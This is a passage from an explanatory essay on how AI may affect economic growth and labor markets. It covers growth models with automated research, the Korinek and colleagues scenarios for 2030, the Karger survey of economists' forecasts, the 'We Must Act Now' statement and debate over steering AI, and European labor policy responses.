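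They reproduce a formula from Charles Jones of Stanford that shows how much depends on those values. The growth rate of ideas is n/(d − a), where n is population growth, d is the difficulty of finding ideas and a is the extent of automation in research. If n is 1 percent and d is 0.66, growth is about 1.5 percent without automation and 6 percent when a is 0.5, and it rises without limit as a approaches 0.66. If d is 3.1, raising a from 0 to 0.9 increases growth only from 0.32 to 0.45 percent. Almeida and colleagues are right that partial automation of research need not raise growth much.

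However, people remain essential to research in both models described above, and neither includes the loop in which output buys more AI researchers. Almeida and colleagues set AGI aside as science fiction but accept that it would make growth explode in standard models. So they disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu much more about which technology is possible than about the economics. Their evidence on the technology dates from January 2024, when they could write that AI had made no fundamental contribution to theory, but AI systems have since proved major mathematical conjectures.

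Askitas gives a technical reason to expect a lasting human role. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, he compares language models to the statistical models economists use to extend a time series. Both predict the next item from earlier ones, and both fail when the future breaks with the past. No model based on Volkswagen's share price could have predicted the crash of 2015, because the company had hidden its cheating on emissions tests. Askitas argues that a language model likewise can't predict an idea nobody has yet expressed, so its statistical limits will "probably preserve an essential role for human judgment".

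The comparison explains well why language models make fluent mistakes, but it is weaker as a limit on what AI can do. Knowing that a system predicts one word at a time doesn't tell us how good its answers can be, and a system that also runs experiments or checks its own proofs gets information that was not in its training text. Askitas has a better-founded worry that if AI displaces the people who write original material, later systems will have worse data to learn from. Even if human judgment remains essential, wages depend on how much of it the economy needs, and a few thousand experts could become very rich without providing work for anyone else.

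In *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (2026, Discussion Paper 18408), Naudé raises a more recent objection, calling the neglect of energy "a glaring gap" in growth theory. This is probably the network's best objection to explosive growth, since better software does not remove the need for electricity, but that need does not protect wages.

### Three scenarios for 2030

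Korinek and colleagues quantify the disagreement for the United States in a paper published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of workers. The scenarios differ in how much of this work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

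| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
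| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, office workers compete with machines and lose pay, while electricians and care workers become scarce because AI can't do their tasks. Total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, so almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI, and they note that no past response to technological change has come close to that size.

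These results are sensitive to how quickly the economy can build data centers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9 percent below its no-AI path if capital is slow to expand and 30 percent above it if capital expands freely. The gains for manual workers also depend on leaving out rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason the model stops at 2030.

Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only about half the rate usually considered explosive. Korinek, who co-wrote the feedback-loop paper with Davidson, leaves the strongest of those loops out of this analysis. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario because research still depends on physical tasks. The economists say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

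They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. All three start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the employment records collected so far aren't enough to distinguish them.

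## What economists now expect and what European policy has taken up

Korinek and colleagues attached no probabilities to their scenarios, but other economists have tried to. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions were about the United States in 2030 and 2050 and took an average of eight hours to answer.

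Karger and colleagues recruited the economists from people who had written papers on AI or growth, speakers at AI conferences, and the staff of leading economics departments. They did not specifically sample the IZA network, although members may have been among those invited. Of 4,866 experts contacted, only 147 finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the list of well-known names. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

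### Forecasts for the United States

Each person forecast what they expect to happen, and also what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

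On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, which already looks too pessimistic for software.

The table gives the median forecasts for the end of the period. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

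| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Same, with rapid AI progress | Participation, 2050 | Same, with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even with rapid progress, no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth. The fall in participation is large, but an aging population explains part of it. With slow AI progress, economists expect 59.2 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, so AI accounts for about 4 percentage points of the fall, or roughly 10 million people. They expect unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, presumably because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. They also expect the labor share to fall from about 55 percent to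 45 percent, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent.

The growth forecast is surprisingly low for a scenario in which, by 2050, machines would have matched people on cost and quality in most work for twenty years. In their written explanations, economists mostly pointed to slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, aging, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

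The argument from slow adoption is reasonable, though two decades is a long time for firms to ignore a cheaper way of doing nearly everything. The argument from precedent is weaker because the AI in this scenario is also unprecedented. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their answers too close to it.

The economists were uncertain. In the rapid scenario, they typically saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and the same chance that it would be above 7 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

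### What the forecasters disagree about

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this and found that economists disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

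They reached this result by splitting up the variation in the economists' forecasts. Most of it, around 80 percent for growth in 2030, comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI accounts for another 16 percent, and disagreement about which level will arrive accounts for only 0.3 percent. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement account for 40 percent and 0.2 percent.

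The last figure is so small because the economists expect rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point by 2030. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. By a rough calculation, raising the chance from 6.7 to 20 percent adds just 0.13 points to expected growth, while the middle half of their overall forecasts covers a full point, from 2 to 3 percent.

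For someone who thinks rapid AI progress would bring 30 percent growth, the same change in probability changes their growth forecast by almost four percentage points, and the speed of progress becomes the main question. Hardly anyone in the sample seems to hold that view. The finding therefore describes disagreement among fairly conventional forecasters and may not apply to their dispute with believers in explosive growth. Almeida and colleagues, for example, disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mostly about the technology.

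Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario combines several abilities, such as research, coding and robotics, so two people who accept "rapid progress" may imagine different AI systems. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. The researchers think the effect is small because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

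The survey also found that 72 percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, while 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a government job guarantee. Among the public, 57 percent supported the job guarantee. Economists expected retraining to raise labor force participation by one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario, in which participation falls by more than three points. Several worried that AI might advance faster than people can retrain.

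### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, a few months after the survey appeared, Cunningham, Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal released a public statement about AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). The number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

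The signatories of the 88-word statement warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build institutions that steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

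The signatories propose no specific policy. The news site Silicon Canals pointed out that the statement also has no employment forecast or timetable, does not call for a pause in AI development, and leaves open who would pay for retraining. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, so their employers have promised nothing. Korinek, one of the organizers, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

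An economist can sign the statement without accepting the case for explosive growth, because it uses the words "may" and "could". Those words are compatible with the 14 percent chance that economists in the survey gave to rapid progress, which would be a good reason to prepare for an upheaval on that scale. The statement is therefore better evidence that economists now take transformative AI seriously than that they expect it.

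At least two signatories belong to the IZA network. Acemoglu has been a Research Fellow since October 2011, according to his IZA profile. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate who studies unemployment, has been one since August 2001 and won the IZA prize in 2005. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* lists him as a signatory.

David Autor of MIT, a fellow since February 2006 according to IZA, probably signed too. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) is a short notice that the center's co-directors signed, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Autor as a co-director of MIT's closely related Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. He has argued since 2024 that AI, used well, could let people with less training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. None of them speaks for the network.

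### Can anyone steer AI?

Acemoglu refused to sign the first draft and helped revise it. He especially welcomed the ending about steering AI, because he regards the pursuit of AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". That view fits the model he built with Restrepo, in which new human tasks are important. He still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters expect, but he sounds more worried than he did in his 2024 estimate. According to The Next Web, he told the New York Times that it would be "really disruptive" if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster.

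Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, declined to sign. He feared readers would associate him with whatever policies the organizers proposed later. He also thinks steering is a bad idea, because inventors can't know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and pay in radiology then boomed. Smith also asks who would do the steering, and expects a panel of experts would reward and punish research more or less at random.

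John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected on similar grounds. He was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

Smith is persuasive about choosing between inventions before anyone has used them, but governments can also change incentives without predicting anything. Many tax systems let firms deduct the cost of machines while taxing wages, which may encourage firms to automate even when a machine is barely better than a worker. Taxing the two more equally would remove that incentive, but it would also make helpful machines more expensive.

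Smith adds that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT, so there may be nothing to fix. Those averages are evidence against a general loss of jobs, but they can hide a decline in particular occupations, such as the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among beginners. They are also weak evidence about the effects of AI that could do whole jobs. Such AI would also be a problem for Acemoglu's idea of steering AI, because a system that can do every task can replace people as easily as help them. Steering would then mean not building it or limiting how firms use it.

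### From a German ministry to Brussels

European governments were discussing automation well before ChatGPT. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. Germany's labor ministry then commissioned Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn to apply the estimate to Germany. Their 2015 study put 42 percent of German workers in high-risk occupations. The figure fell to 12 percent when they looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing, because many people in those occupations also did tasks that were hard to automate.

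This is a clear case of a government paying for task-based research, but the ZEW institute in Mannheim, not IZA, carried out the study. The 12 percent figure is out of date because it relied on judgments from 2013 about what machines could do.

Gregory now works at LISER, a more direct link to the network's new home. On July 15, 2026, two days after the American statement, he spoke at a one-hour online policy round table on AI and European labor markets. The program in IAB's *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Transformation in Europe* (2026) lists his talk on how AI spreads across firms and Patrick Thill of LISER as chair. Researchers from Maastricht and from IAB, the research institute of Germany's employment agency, spoke about workers' outcomes and changes within firms. The event shows that LISER takes part in policy discussion, but not that anyone changed a policy as a result.

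A week later, on July 22, European Commission Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu presented plans for a high-level expert group on AI and the labor market. The group is to examine medium- and long-term effects, according to Agence Europe's *'AI' at work, access to employment, inequalities*. This would let its members consider AGI as well as gradual change, though much will depend on whom the Commission appoints. The plan alone doesn't show that the network has influenced policy, but a seat for one of its members or a report that relied on its papers would.

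There is little evidence that the network has influenced European AI policy. IZA advised the Commission on labor questions in the past, and Germany's labor minister spoke at its anniversary in 2023, but neither fact connects it to a particular decision about AI. European officials and labor economists share the view that AI changes jobs and working conditions more than it abolishes work, but they could easily have reached it separately.

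Current policy reflects that view. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page covers AI alongside platform work, the right to disconnect after hours, and guidance on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. In March 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, unions and civic groups, adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management. The EESC (2026) lists aims that include stronger workers' rights, better jobs and a digital transformation that is fair, competitive and inclusive. These goals are sensible for people who have jobs but would do little for those whose work had lost its market value.

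One recent proposal would help in either case. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, call for a permanent unit in the Commission's employment department that would publish live dashboards. Participants at a workshop in Brussels chose four things for the unit to track: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and the labor share.

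Junior vacancies would probably give the earliest warning, but they could fall under either gradual change or a much larger transformation. The labor share is a better way to tell the two apart. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, it hardly changes by 2030 if AI has modest effects but falls steeply if the effects are extreme. However, it may not move much until the change is well under way. Goodger and Wierzbicka also want AI companies to give researchers access to data on how people use their systems, which could show earlier than national income figures whether firms are handing whole jobs to AI.
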